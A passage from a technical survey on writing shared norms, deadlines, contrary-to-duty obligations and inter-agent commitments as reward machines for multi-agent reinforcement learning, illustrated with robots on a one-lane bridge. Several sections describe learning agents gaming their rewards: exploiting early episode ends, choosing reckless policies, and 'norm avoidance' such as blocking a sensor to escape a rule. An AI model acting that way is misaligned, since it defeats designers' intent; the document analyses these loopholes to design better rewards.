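A designer could train the agents with machines based on one strategy and use a permissive team machine to check whether they have followed the norm. Two agents that meet at the other gate would then have departed from their training but not broken the norm.

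## Writing shared prohibitions and obligations as reward machines

A reward machine for a norm needs separate transitions for violations, usually with a penalty, to distinguish breaking a rule from not finishing a task. The team machines of Neary and colleagues reward only completing the task, so a run that breaks a rule receives the same reward of 0 as a run that stops early.

No published paper appears to combine multi-agent reward machines with norms directly. The closest is *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (2024), which constructs reward machines that steer agents towards an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. The paper presents these incentives as a complement to norms, not as a way of writing them. Other researchers have written norms as conditions that a program can monitor, and as automata that penalise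 a single learner. A designer can combine these ideas with Neary and colleagues' format, but nobody seems to have tested the combination on a team.

### A prohibition on a one-lane bridge

Suppose robot E travels east over a one-lane bridge and robot W travels west. Each crosses repeatedly, returning by another road. They share two rules: they must never be on the bridge together, and W must let E go first if E is waiting at its end.

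In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, a paper on normative multi-agent systems, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) consider a similar norm for two cars at opposite ends of a narrowed road. Car c1 must move and car c2 must wait, or c2 pays a fine of €10,000. They write each norm as a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction.

The rule against sharing the bridge is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step. Its machine has four states: free, E on, W on and error. If one robot enters while the other is on the bridge, the machine outputs −1 and moves to the error state, which it never leaves.

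The rule that E goes first also depends on the order of events. If W is on the bridge and E is waiting, W may have jumped the queue, or E may have arrived after W set off. The machine therefore has to record whether E was already waiting when W entered. A machine for both rules has six states, including the error state:

| Current state | E arrives | E enters | E leaves | W enters | W leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
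| Free | E waiting | – | – | W on | – |
| E waiting | – | E on | – | Error, −1 | – |
| E on | – | – | Free | Error, −1 | – |
| W on | W on, E waiting | – | – | – | Free |
| W on, E waiting | – | Error, −1 | – | – | E waiting |

In the last row, E has priority but still has to wait until W is off the bridge.

The robots may also enter in the same step, and the machine may read the two entries in either order. With only the rule against sharing the bridge, the robot whose entry it reads last would look like the offender. If E was waiting, the priority rule removes this ambiguity by making W the offender in either order. W has entered an occupied bridge if the machine reads E's entry first, and has gone ahead of E if it reads W's entry first.

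Dell'Anna and colleagues distinguish between sanctioning, which discourages a violation, and regimentation, which makes it impossible. A barrier across the bridge would regiment the rule. A reward machine can only sanction, because W can still drive onto the bridge even if the machine has no transition for that event.

### An obligation with a deadline

The two rules could keep W waiting a long time. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that their road norm works well in light traffic, but heavy traffic from c1's side makes the opposite queue grow too long. On the bridge, E could also stop halfway across and block W without breaking either rule.

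The designer can add an obligation for a robot to leave the bridge within 20 steps of entering. The machine for one robot then needs an event for each time step. It has one state for "off the bridge" and 20 for the number of steps since the robot entered. The twentieth step without an exit is a violation. With 100 positions and five moves, these 21 states need 10,500 table entries.

If the deadline is an event, such as a warning light, the machine needs only two states, "off the bridge" and "must leave", and 1,000 entries. When the robot leaves the bridge, the machine returns to the first state. If the light comes on while the robot must leave, the machine outputs −1.

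*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) gives general formulas for violations of this kind. An achievement obligation requires the agent to bring about α after a trigger β and before a deadline δ. The agent violates it if the following formula becomes true:

◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ))

Here ◇ means "at some point" and U means "until". In the example, β is the robot entering, α is the robot leaving and δ is the warning light. A maintenance obligation instead requires α to hold at every step from the trigger to the deadline, so the agent violates it if α fails at any step before then:

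◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α))

The rule that W must stay off the bridge from E's entry until E's exit has this form.

A machine can't detect a breach of an obligation that has no deadline, because the robot could always leave later. Similarly, if a training episode ends before the deadline, the robot has neither met nor broken its obligation, and the machine outputs 0. A robot that can end an episode early could exploit this, so the designer may want to treat the end of the episode as a deadline too.

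### A duty that begins with a violation

Some duties, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after someone has broken a rule. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent should keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, it should see that an order is placed next.

Suppose that if W enters the bridge while E is on it, W must back off before the warning light comes on. An error state can't represent this duty, because nothing W does after the machine reaches that state changes the machine's state or reward. The designer can replace the error state with one called "W must back off". The machine outputs −1 when W enters. If W backs off in time, the machine returns to "E on" without a further penalty. If the light comes on first, it outputs another −1.

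Without discounting, W therefore gets 0 if it waits, −1 if it enters and backs off, and −2 if it enters and stays. W has a reason not to enter, and a separate reason to back off if it does.

The penalty for entering must remain even if W backs off. If the machine cancelled it, the rule would become "W may enter an occupied bridge if it backs off in time". *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses the same mistake using a well-known puzzle about a cottage, which must have no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. Treating the white fence as an exception loses part of the original prohibition, because a white fence is better than one of another colour but still undesirable.

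*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) shows that a supervisor that checks actions against norms can fail to distinguish the second-best action from the worst. Suppose an agent must do *a*, and must do *b* if it doesn't do *a*. If it can do only one thing at a time, the duty to do *a* implies a prohibition on *b* and on every other action. The paper suggests graded penalties, as in the bridge machine, but leaves open whether an agent can learn to handle such cases without further help from the supervisor.

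A robot that learns to obey the main rule during training gets little practice at the duty that follows a breach. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* tests such a duty by forcing the agent into the violation and checking what it ought to do from there. A designer could similarly start some training episodes with both robots already on the bridge.

### Rules for one robot and rules for the pair

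Norms differ in how much an agent must know about others to comply. *NormGym* (2026) is a test environment in which a newcomer must infer a community's hidden norm from others' behaviour and public sanctions. Its 50 norms fall into four families, which regulate where an agent may go, how or when it may act, how it must behave relative to others, and how the group allocates a shared resource. A queuing rule, for example, requires the newcomer to track other agents' positions and their order in the queue.

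A rule that each robot must sound its horn before entering the bridge applies to each robot separately, so the designer can give each one a copy of the same small reward machine, which tracks only that robot's horn and entry.

The rule against sharing the bridge can't be split in this way. If W's event set contains only W's own entries and exits, then E's entry is a hidden event in the four-state machine for this rule alone. E's entry leads from "free" to "E on" and from "W on" to the error state, so the two states in each pair merge. W's exit leads from "W on" to "free" but leaves the error state unchanged. Since "W on" and the error state have already merged, "free" and the error state must merge too, which puts all four states in one class. W's machine therefore has a single state and can't record whether W has broken the rule.

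Any fixed penalty for W's entry would also be wrong, because the penalty should be 1 if E is on the bridge and 0 if the bridge is free.

If both robots observe every entry and exit, no states merge, and each individual machine matches the team machine. The split then preserves the rule, but each robot also receives a penalty for the other's violations.

The designer could instead rewrite the rule as two individual prohibitions: E must not enter while W is on the bridge, and W must not enter while E is on it. Each robot still needs the other's position, but the machine can penalise just the robot that entered second. Simultaneous entry needs its own event, because neither robot enters an occupied bridge.

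Other rules apply only to the group. Suppose at least one robot must report a loose plank before nightfall. Either robot can satisfy the rule alone, and the group breaks it only if neither reports the plank. Assigning the duty to individual robots would change the rule. If both robots had to report the plank, one report would be unnecessary, and if only E had to, W would have no responsibility.

The plank rule also requires the agents to share information. If E can't observe W's report, E's machine merges the violation with the satisfactory end, as agent 2's machine did in the generator task. To prevent this, W must tell E about the report, although E has no duty to report the plank again.

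### How synthesised machines treat invariants

Varricchione and colleagues include prohibitions in their method for deriving machines from a strategy. The goal formula can require an invariant φ in two ways:

- ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ □φ means that the team can keep φ true forever.
- ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ φ U ψ means that the team can eventually reach the goal ψ and keep φ true until then.

For the "always" formula, the machine outputs −1 when an event breaks φ and 0 otherwise. For the "until" formula, it outputs 1 when the team reaches ψ and 0 otherwise, including when someone breaks φ. In both cases, breaking φ leads to the error state.

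Suppose φ is "the robots are not both on the bridge" and ψ is "both robots have crossed". With the "until" formula, success gives a reward of 1, while breaking the rule and running out of time both give 0. If a careful policy succeeds in 60% of runs and runs out of time in the rest, its expected undiscounted reward is 0.60. A reckless policy that succeeds in 65% of runs and breaks the rule in 35% has an expected reward of 0.65, so the robots learn to be reckless. With an additional penalty of 1 for each breach, the reckless policy's expected reward would fall to 0.30, while the careful policy's would stay at 0.60.

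Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge that giving 0 for a breach is counterintuitive, but they need it so that the expected reward equals the team's chance of success, as their theorem requires. They also point out that the agents must maintain the invariant to receive any reward. This gives the robots a reason to obey the rule while they can still succeed, but not once they can no longer meet the deadline.

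The "until" formula also requires φ to hold only until the goal ψ is reached. If the last step of the strategy reaches ψ and breaks φ at the same time, the machine still outputs 1. For example, if the goal were a signal box on the bridge, W might reach it by stepping onto the bridge while E was still there.

The "always" formula penalises the breach, but it gives the robots no reason to cross. They can guarantee the best possible reward of 0 by never going onto the bridge. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a similar problem with a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage if the garage is perfectly safe and every trip carries a small risk.

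The designer can't solve this by joining the two formulas, because Varricchione and colleagues allow only one temporal goal in each task. They also require the invariant to be a condition on the current state. The simplified game would need a new fact, such as "W entered while E was waiting", to include the rule that E goes first. The designer would have to add similar facts for deadlines and for duties that follow violations.

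### What the error state leaves out

Varricchione and colleagues assume that every agent can always observe when the invariant becomes false. If W enters while E is on the bridge, both individual machines therefore enter their error states in the same step, and each robot receives −1 under the "always" formula. This reward leaves out three things that matter for a norm.

The shared penalty doesn't depend on who was at fault. E receives the same penalty as W even if E was crossing correctly. If W enters an occupied bridge in one crossing out of ten and E can't influence this, E can avoid the penalty only by staying off the bridge. The shared penalty therefore discourages E from crossing even when the rule allows it.

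The error state also doesn't record how serious the breach was. The machine outputs −1 both for a brief overlap at one end and for a head-on collision. Further breaches add no penalty, because the machine never leaves the error state. The designer could define separate events for the two cases, with different penalties, but the theorem about probabilities would no longer apply.

Finally, the error state doesn't specify what the robots should do. They may be facing each other in the middle of the bridge, but neither would gain anything by backing off.

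To penalise only W, a designer can have both robots' machines track the same states but output different rewards. When W enters an occupied bridge, W's machine outputs −1 and E's outputs 0. The robots still need to tell each other when they enter and leave the bridge. However, the individual rewards now differ from the team reward, so Varricchione and colleagues' result, that they match, no longer holds.

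### Whether the probability bounds help

For "always" goals, Varricchione and colleagues also give bounds on the probability that the team breaks the invariant. Let q be this probability and qᵢ the probability that agent i's machine outputs −1 while the whole team acts together. In the paper's notation, these are −V for the team and −Vᵢ for agent i. The theorem states that

max{q₁, …, qₙ} ≤ q ≤ min{1, q₁ + … + qₙ}

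This follows from the Fréchet inequalities for "at least one". Suppose q₁ is 4% and q₂ is 7%. The team's probability would be 7% if agent 1 failed only in runs where agent 2 also failed, and 11% if they never failed in the same run.

But the paper assumes that all agents see every breach, so their machines output −1 in exactly the same runs, and every qᵢ equals q. The lower bound is then the exact answer. For ten agents with a breach in 10% of runs, the theorem gives a range from 10% to 100%, although any single agent's machine is enough to show that the answer is 10%.

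The proof depends on the same assumption. Varricchione and colleagues' theorem about matching rewards covers only sequences of events that can occur while the team follows its strategy. A successful strategy for an "always" goal never breaks the invariant, so the theorem doesn't cover breaches. The rewards match after a breach only because every agent observes it.

The bounds would be more useful if each machine recorded only its own agent's violations. If each run stopped at the first breach and exactly one robot was at fault for it, the two robots' probabilities could be added to get the pair's. With 4% for E and 7% for W, the pair would break the rule in 11% of runs, and the designer would know which robot needed more training.

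### The office experiment

Varricchione and colleagues tested an invariant in only one of their four environments, with a single agent. The agent had to collect coffee and mail on a 12-by-9 grid and take them to an office without breaking any decorations. It trained for 60 episodes of 100,000 steps each, with an exploration rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5.

The experiment compared the synthesised machine with the hand-written one by Toro Icarte and colleagues. Under ordinary Q-learning, the agent reached the best reward per step sooner with the synthesised machine, but it learned faster with the hand-written one under the method that updates several machine states after each step. Varricchione and colleagues think this is because the hand-written machine provides four such updates per step and the synthesised one only three.

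These results show that an agent can learn quickly with a synthesised machine that includes an invariant, but not how well it obeys the invariant, because Varricchione and colleagues measured average reward per step and didn't report how many decorations the agent broke. An agent receives 0 whether it breaks a decoration or wanders around until time runs out. The experiment also had only one agent, so it didn't test the assumption that everyone sees every breach.

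### Separate automata for each norm

A different approach uses a "restraining bolt", named after the device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) add an authority's rules to a learner that already has its own task. The authority writes the rules in temporal logic and may use different information about the world than the learner does. For example, a robot might know its position and speed, while the authority reads a sensor on the bridge.

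A program converts each rule into an automaton, and the learner uses the automata's states along with its own state, as it would with a reward machine. The original method adds a reward for satisfying a rule to the learner's task reward.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adapted the method to norms by penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance. Rewards for compliance can encourage an agent to prolong its run, because it also earns them when the norm requires nothing of it. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 for every step on which it breaks no rule, and 1 for finishing its task. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can earn 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 by never finishing.

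Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's version also handles repeated violations differently from an automaton with an error state. The automaton returns to its initial state after a breach of an achievement obligation. After a breach of a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the breach, because the obligation still applies. If W stays on the bridge while it is obliged to keep off, it receives a new penalty at every step, so a longer overlap leads to a larger total penalty.

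Neufeld and colleagues prove that, if the norms don't conflict, a policy that is optimal for every norm minimises the discounted number of violations of each. This differs from minimising the probability that any violation occurs. Because of the discounting, postponing a violation also improves the result. At a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 20 steps later counts about an eighth as much.

Their method calculates the smallest penalties that make the agent follow the norms in a given order of priority. In one test, a travelling merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attacked it there, had to give up its goods. The penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for keeping the goods. When the researchers forced the merchant through one dangerous area, it gave up its goods there and then avoided the next dangerous area.

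The second penalty is 23 times the first because the merchant needs a stronger incentive to obey a norm that makes it give up its valuable cargo. The ratio doesn't measure how much worse it is to keep the goods, so a designer who also wants to represent the seriousness of each violation would need to record it separately.

For a different pair of norms in the same small environment, the calculation took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore search for suitable penalties by trial and error, with 100 trials for each set of norms, and train neural networks instead of tables. They tested this on a version of Pac-Man. The table shows the average number of violations per game for one of their two learning algorithms, over 20 trained agents that played 10,000 games each.

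| Norm | Without norms | With norms |
|---|---|---|
| Never eat a ghost | 3.64 | 0.005 |
| Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 | 0.73 | 0.056 |
| Pause for a turn after eating a ghost | 3.39 | 0.003 |

The last norm is a duty that applies after a violation. In tests with all three norms, the agents had to eat a ghost to meet the obligation, even though this broke the prohibition. They ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and almost always paused afterwards. Compliance also lowered the average score, from 1,498 without norms to 839 when agents had to avoid eating ghosts.

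All these experiments with restraining bolts involve a single learner. The automata would fit the bridge well, because the designer could attach each prohibition and its penalty to the robot that must obey it. But each robot would still have to observe the other's entries and exits, and if both learned at the same time, the proofs for single agents would no longer apply.

The robots might also learn to avoid a norm without breaking it. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. On the bridge, W could leave a crate on the spot where E has to stop. The labelling function would then never output "E arrives", and W could always go first without a penalty.

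## Commitments between agents

The rules of the one-lane bridge bind both robots, whether or not the robots have agreed to them. Agents can also create duties by making promises to one another. Researchers in multi-agent systems call such a promise a commitment. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, write it as C(x, y, r, u), which means that the debtor x promises the creditor y that if the condition r holds, the result u will hold too.

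In the buttons task, A3 could promise A2: "If you are on the red button, I will join you within five steps." A3 is the debtor and A2 is the creditor. The condition is that A2 is on the red button, and the result is that A3 joins A2 within five steps.

### The life of a commitment

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) presents the life of a commitment as a state diagram. The table applies the main states to A3's promise. The papers call a commitment in force "detached" because the duty no longer depends on a condition.

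| State | Meaning | A3's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The condition does not hold yet | A2 is not on the button |
| In force | The condition holds, but the result does not | A2 is waiting for A3 |
| Discharged | The result holds | A3 has joined A2 |
| Violated | The debtor has failed to deliver while the commitment was in force | Five steps have passed without A3 |
| Expired | The condition can no longer come about | The episode ends before A2 reaches the button |
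| Terminated | The duty has ended without success or failure | A2 has released A3 |

If A3 cancels the commitment before A2 reaches the button, the commitment terminates, but if A3 cancels afterwards, A3 violates it. In the planning rules of Meneguzzi and colleagues, A2 can release A3 from the commitment at either stage.

A3 could therefore cancel without penalty when A2 is one step from the button, even if A2 crossed the grid because of the promise. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) allows stricter rules by adding a third party to each commitment, the group in which the debtor and creditor make it. The group can set a policy on when a debtor may cancel, and it settles disputes.

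Singh also points out that a debtor can create or cancel a commitment by saying so, but usually can't discharge one that way. To discharge its commitment, for example, A3 has to actually be on the button. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar principle to a life cycle with nine statuses. A commitment becomes binding only when the other party accepts the same version of the proposal, and it is discharged only when the creditor has verified the debtor's evidence. Insufficient evidence is not by itself a violation, since the debtor may still have work to do.

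Chopra and Singh's language Cupid adds deadlines to commitments. *Tosca* (2017) illustrates it with a merchant who sends a customer a quote. If the customer doesn't pay within ten time points, the merchant's commitment expires. If the customer pays but the merchant doesn't ship within five time points of the payment, the merchant violates the commitment.

### Commitment machines

Researchers had turned commitments into automata long before anyone proposed reward machines. In *Commitment Machines*, Yolum and Singh wanted to let software agents trade more flexibly than a fixed sequence of messages allows. Their example is NetBill, a protocol for selling electronic goods. The customer requests a quote, the merchant sends it, and the customer accepts. The merchant then delivers the goods in encrypted form, the customer pays, and the merchant sends a receipt that the customer can use to decrypt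 them.

A commitment machine doesn't list the permitted transitions. The designer describes each state by the facts and commitments that hold in it, and each action by its effect on them. A program infers the transitions using these rules:

- When the result of a commitment becomes true, the commitment ends.
- When the condition becomes true first, an unconditional commitment to the result replaces the conditional one.
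- When the result becomes true before the condition, the commitment ends and the debtor owes nothing more.

Suppose the merchant has promised a receipt in return for payment. If the merchant sends the receipt before the customer pays, the merchant has kept the promise, and the customer still owes the money for the goods. The original protocol doesn't allow this order, but the commitment machine does. The machine also lets the merchant send a quote that nobody has requested.

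The NetBill machine has eight states and six actions. A run may end after a request, after an offer, or once the customer has the goods and receipt and the merchant has the money. An offer may be left open because the merchant owes nothing until the customer accepts it. A run must not end while the customer still has to pay.

Yolum and Singh also show how to compile such a machine into an ordinary finite automaton. They prove that the automaton has at most one next state for each action and never allows a run that the commitment machine forbids. With some further restrictions, it can also reproduce the effect of every permitted run. Singh's *Formalizing Communication Protocols for Multiagent Systems* later extended the approach to protocols that never end, which would suit a promise that A3 renews each time A2 returns to the button.

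A commitment machine outputs no rewards. The NetBill machine also has no deadlines, so a customer who never pays has only left the transaction unfinished. To penalise a broken commitment, a reward machine needs a separate transition for the breach, as it does for a breach of any other norm.

### Promises, norms and reliance

A commitment differs from a norm that binds everyone in who owes the duty and who can waive it. Singh, for example, expresses a taboo as a commitment that every member of a group owes to the whole group and that no member can cancel. If the group forbids leaving the red button early, A2 can't excuse A3 from that rule, but A2 can release A3 from a promise made only to A2.

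In Singh's account, the norms of a society are commitments about commitments, such as a duty to answer whoever contacts you. These general duties lead agents to take on particular ones.

An agent can also rely on another without any promise. A1 can't reach the goal unless A2 and A3 press the red button, but neither has promised A1 anything. They go to the button because their individual reward machines reward them for pressing it. If A3 left for a task with a higher reward, A1 would have no claim against A3.

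This is close to an older meaning of "commitment". Singh notes in a retrospective that traditional AI research used the word for a single agent's attachment to a belief or course of action. An agent whose learned policy always takes it to the red button is committed in that sense, even if it has no obligation to anyone.

The boundary is less clear when nobody has stated the duty. For Singh, the understanding that people don't push into a bus queue is an implicit commitment, which members acquire by belonging to the group. A3's habit could become an implicit commitment if the whole group came to treat it as a duty, but not just by being regular.

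### The red-button promise as a reward machine

The following machine for A3's promise is an illustration that combines Neary and colleagues' format with the life cycle above. It does not come from the papers on either. Its inputs are the arrivals and departures of A2 and A3 at the red button, and an event called "step passes".

| Current state | A2 on red | A2 off red | A3 on red | A3 off red | Step passes |
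|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on red | In force, 0 steps | – | A3 waiting | – | – |
| A3 waiting | Kept | – | – | Neither on red | – |
| In force, k steps (k = 0 to 3) | – | Neither on red | Kept | – | In force, k + 1 steps |
| In force, 4 steps | – | Neither on red | Kept | – | Broken, −1 for A3 |

"Kept" and "Broken" have no outgoing transitions, so the machine has nine states. Without the deadline, four would be enough: neither on red, A3 waiting, in force, and kept. The deadline adds four states for counting and one for the breach. At 500 table entries per state, A3's table grows from 2,000 entries to 4,500.

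The machine uses the state "A3 waiting" to track whether A3 is still on the button. This matters because, under Yolum and Singh's rules, a debtor can keep a promise before the condition holds. If the result were "A3 has stepped onto the button", A3 could step on and off before A2 came, and would then owe nothing.

The designer also has to decide what happens when A2 leaves. Here the promise becomes conditional again, and A3 gets five new steps if A2 returns.

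The deadline also needs an exact definition. If A3 arrives on the fifth step and the machine reads "step passes" before the arrival, it records a breach. The labelling function should therefore output "step passes" only when none of the other events occurs. A time limit in Cupid excludes its right-hand end, so a designer who writes the promise in Cupid would have to set the limit to A2's arrival plus six for the fifth step to count.

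When A3 breaks its commitment, its machine outputs −1 and A2's outputs 0. The designer could also give A2 a reward of 1 as compensation, but A2 might then earn this reward by stepping onto the button whenever A3 is too far away to arrive in time. On a ten-by-ten grid, A3 can be up to 18 moves away even without walls.

*Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) calls a commitment safe if the debtor has established enough control to guarantee that it can discharge the commitment. By that standard, A3's promise is not quite safe even from five moves away. In Neary and colleagues' experiments, each move had a 2% chance of going wrong, so all five succeed with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%, and A3 would break its promise about one time in ten. It could lower the risk by waiting next to the button, or by promising to arrive within eight steps.

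### What the debtor and the creditor must observe

Projecting this machine with the published event sets removes the promise from both individual machines. The published sets contain no event for the passing of a step, so we assume that both agents also observe when a step passes.

A3 can't observe A2's arrivals and departures, so states linked by these events merge. A2's arrival links "neither on red" to "in force, 0 steps", and its departure links every state in which the promise is in force to "neither on red", so all these states belong to one class. "Step passes" leads from one state in this class to "broken" and from another to a state still in the class, so the rule for visible events merges "broken" into the class. "A3 waiting" and "kept" together form the only other class.

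A3's machine now has two states, off the button and on it. The debtor can't tell when its promise comes into force or when it is late. No fixed penalty would be right, as with the rule against sharing the bridge.

A2's machine also shrinks to two states. A2 can't observe A3's arrival, so "kept" merges with the states in which the promise is in force, and "broken" merges with them too, as before. A2 can still learn that A3 has arrived, because the red press is a shared event. If the press always follows as soon as both agents are on the button, the designer can make the press the promised result. A2 could then check whether the promise was kept without being told of A3's arrival, but A3 still wouldn't know that A2 was waiting.

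Both agents must observe the condition, the result and the deadline of a promise if both their machines are to track it. The debtor needs the condition and the deadline to act in time, and the result to know that its duty is over. The creditor needs all three to recognise a breach and to know what it can release the debtor from. In the example, A2 and A3 must each add the other's arrivals and departures to their own sets. Each individual machine then has all nine states, because none merge.

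Chopra and Singh likewise argue that, to interact effectively, agents need to know the state of their own commitments. An agent needs this knowledge to use a promise, but the promise can exist without it. Singh gives the example of a professor who offers a student a research post by letter. The professor becomes committed when he or she posts the letter, even if it gets lost and the student never finds out.

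Sharing the events also has a drawback. A2's arrival becomes a shared event, so neither machine moves until A3 confirms it, and A3 could postpone its own deadline by not answering. A neutral observer that reports A2's arrival would remove this incentive, though A3 would still have to receive the report.

### Why a debtor would keep its promise

A penalty of 1 deters A3 from breaking its promise only if A3 would gain less than 1 by breaking it, and someone has to impose the penalty. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets self-interested learning agents agree on penalties and payments among themselves.

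Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on the state and their actions. The transfers always sum to zero. The contract applies for the whole game if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they play without it. An agent under contract can still choose any action.

The simplest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

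| Own choice | Other's choice | Own reward without contract | Own reward with contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | −1.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | −1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −2 | −2 |

Without the contract, each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2. Any transfer above 1 makes cooperating the better choice, so under the contract both cooperate and get −1. Each player therefore has a reason to accept it.

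The contract must bind the agents before they act. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast this with "gifting", in which agents may give away reward as they play. Gifting can't change which outcomes are stable, because a selfish agent has no reason to give when the time comes.

Their main theorem concerns games that all agents fully observe, and sets of strategies from which no agent would gain by departing at any point. If the agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every such set of strategies achieves the highest possible total reward. The range must include transfers of up to R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 10, the discounted total for an agent that receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

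The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents accept only if they do at least as well as without a contract. The proposer can keep everything above that, so it gains most by making the total payoff as large as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could demand an extra payment of 1 for signing, which would leave it with 0 and the other player with −2, the same as the other player would get without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair. Limiting the transfers would help but might reduce the total. The theorem no longer holds if several agents can propose contracts.

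A contract must also identify who deviated from the plan. In general, this requires knowing every agent's actions, but the states alone are enough if each deviation leads to a recognisably different next state. A3's promise meets this condition if the contract can read both agents' positions.

Suppose A3's arrival is worth 1 to A2 and nothing to A3, and A3 has to give up an errand worth 0.6 to get there in time. Under a contract that fines A3 by 1 for staying away, A3 gets 0 if it comes and −0.4 if it runs the errand, so it comes. But A3 would not sign this contract, because it gets 0.6 by refusing. If A2 also pays A3 0.7 on signing, A3 ends up with 0.7 and A2 with 0.3, and both are better off. If A3's arrival were worth only 0.5 to A2, no payment would make both better off, and the total reward would be higher if A3 ran its errand.

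### Contracts in practice

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. They ran each method five times.

| Game | The dilemma | What the contract transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, n agents | All get n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, but a lone defector gets n + 1 | Up to n from each defector to the others |
| Public Goods | Each unit invested returns 1.2 units, which all agents share | Up to 1.2 for each unit that an agent does not invest |
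| Harvest | Apples grow faster near other apples, but each agent gains by eating them now | Up to 10 for eating an apple where few are left |
| Cleanup | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, which earns nothing | Up to 0.2 to the cleaner for each piece of waste |
| Emergency Merge | Slow cars hold up an ambulance that loses 100 per step | Up to 100 per unit of distance, from the ambulance to cars that stay behind it |

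In Public Goods with four agents, an agent gets back only 0.3 of each unit it invests, so it loses 0.7. Investing becomes worthwhile if the agent must transfer more than 0.7 to others for each unit it doesn't invest.

The comparison included agents that trained separately, agents that could make gifts, and a central learner that maximised total reward. With standard learning methods, agents under contracts reached the best possible total in the Prisoner's Dilemma at every team size. They did worse in the larger versions of Cleanup and in Harvest. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that agents early in training don't yet know how to act under a given contract, so the proposer misjudges its value and settles on a poor one.

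Training therefore has two stages. For the first nine-tenths of training, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to respond to each. Their behaviour in the game then stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, the agents at least matched the central learner in the three more complex games, except in Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best because the grid was so large that the agents hardly got in each other's way. In Public Goods, the central learner did better than the split method, particularly with more agents.

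These results show that selfish agents can learn to agree on useful transfers when a designer has chosen what the transfers depend on. Christoffersen and colleagues wrote each type of contract by hand, and the agents chose only the amount. The environment also carried out every transfer automatically, so the experiments did not test whether a debtor would pay.

Under such a contract, an agent can't break its word. Christoffersen and colleagues note that their agents maximise the reward as modified by the contract. If A3 stays away and pays, it has complied with the contract, whereas under a commitment it has broken its promise to A2. A group that cares about the difference needs to keep the "broken" state in its machine, because other duties can depend on that state. Cupid allows this by treating a violation as an event. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a merchant who violates a commitment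 to ship then owes the customer a 110% refund.

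## Norms that conflict across agents

A merchant who has promised the last item in stock to two customers can keep only one promise. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a norm conflict as two obligatory results that aren't possible together. With several agents, the obligations may fall on different agents, and each agent's own norms may look reasonable.

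On the one-lane bridge, where robot E travels east and robot W travels west, norms can clash in four ways:

- One robot has two incompatible norms. W must stop halfway for an inspection, but no robot may stop on the bridge.
- Either robot can meet its norm, but they can't both do so. E may cross only after W, W may cross only after E, and both must cross.
- The norms clash only in some situations. W must leave the bridge within 20 steps, but it must not move while a worker is on the bridge. W can obey both rules unless a worker stays too long.
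- The robots' machines reward opposed outcomes. E's machine outputs 1 if E is the first to cross that day, and W's machine outputs 1 if W is.

Opposed rewards may be what the designer wants, as in a race, which is supposed to have a loser. In the other three conflicts, someone has to change a norm or decide which norm takes priority.

A designer can find some conflicts by comparing the norms. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, study an assistant that takes instructions from a user. A conflict between two norms is direct if they concern the same behaviour, indirect if one behaviour includes the other, and intersecting if the behaviours overlap only partly. An indirect conflict arises, for example, if a patient forbids the assistant to share her medical records but allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions.

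The conflict about the worker depends on what happens on the bridge. *Detection of Runtime Normative Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems based on Execution Scenarios* calls clashes that depend on the order of events "runtime conflicts" and tests for them using scenarios of how the system might run.

### The crossing-order conflict

Suppose E and W must each cross once, and each may go only after the other. Their individual machines are:

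- E's machine: waiting → W crosses → free to go → E crosses → done
- W's machine: waiting → E crosses → free to go → W crosses → done

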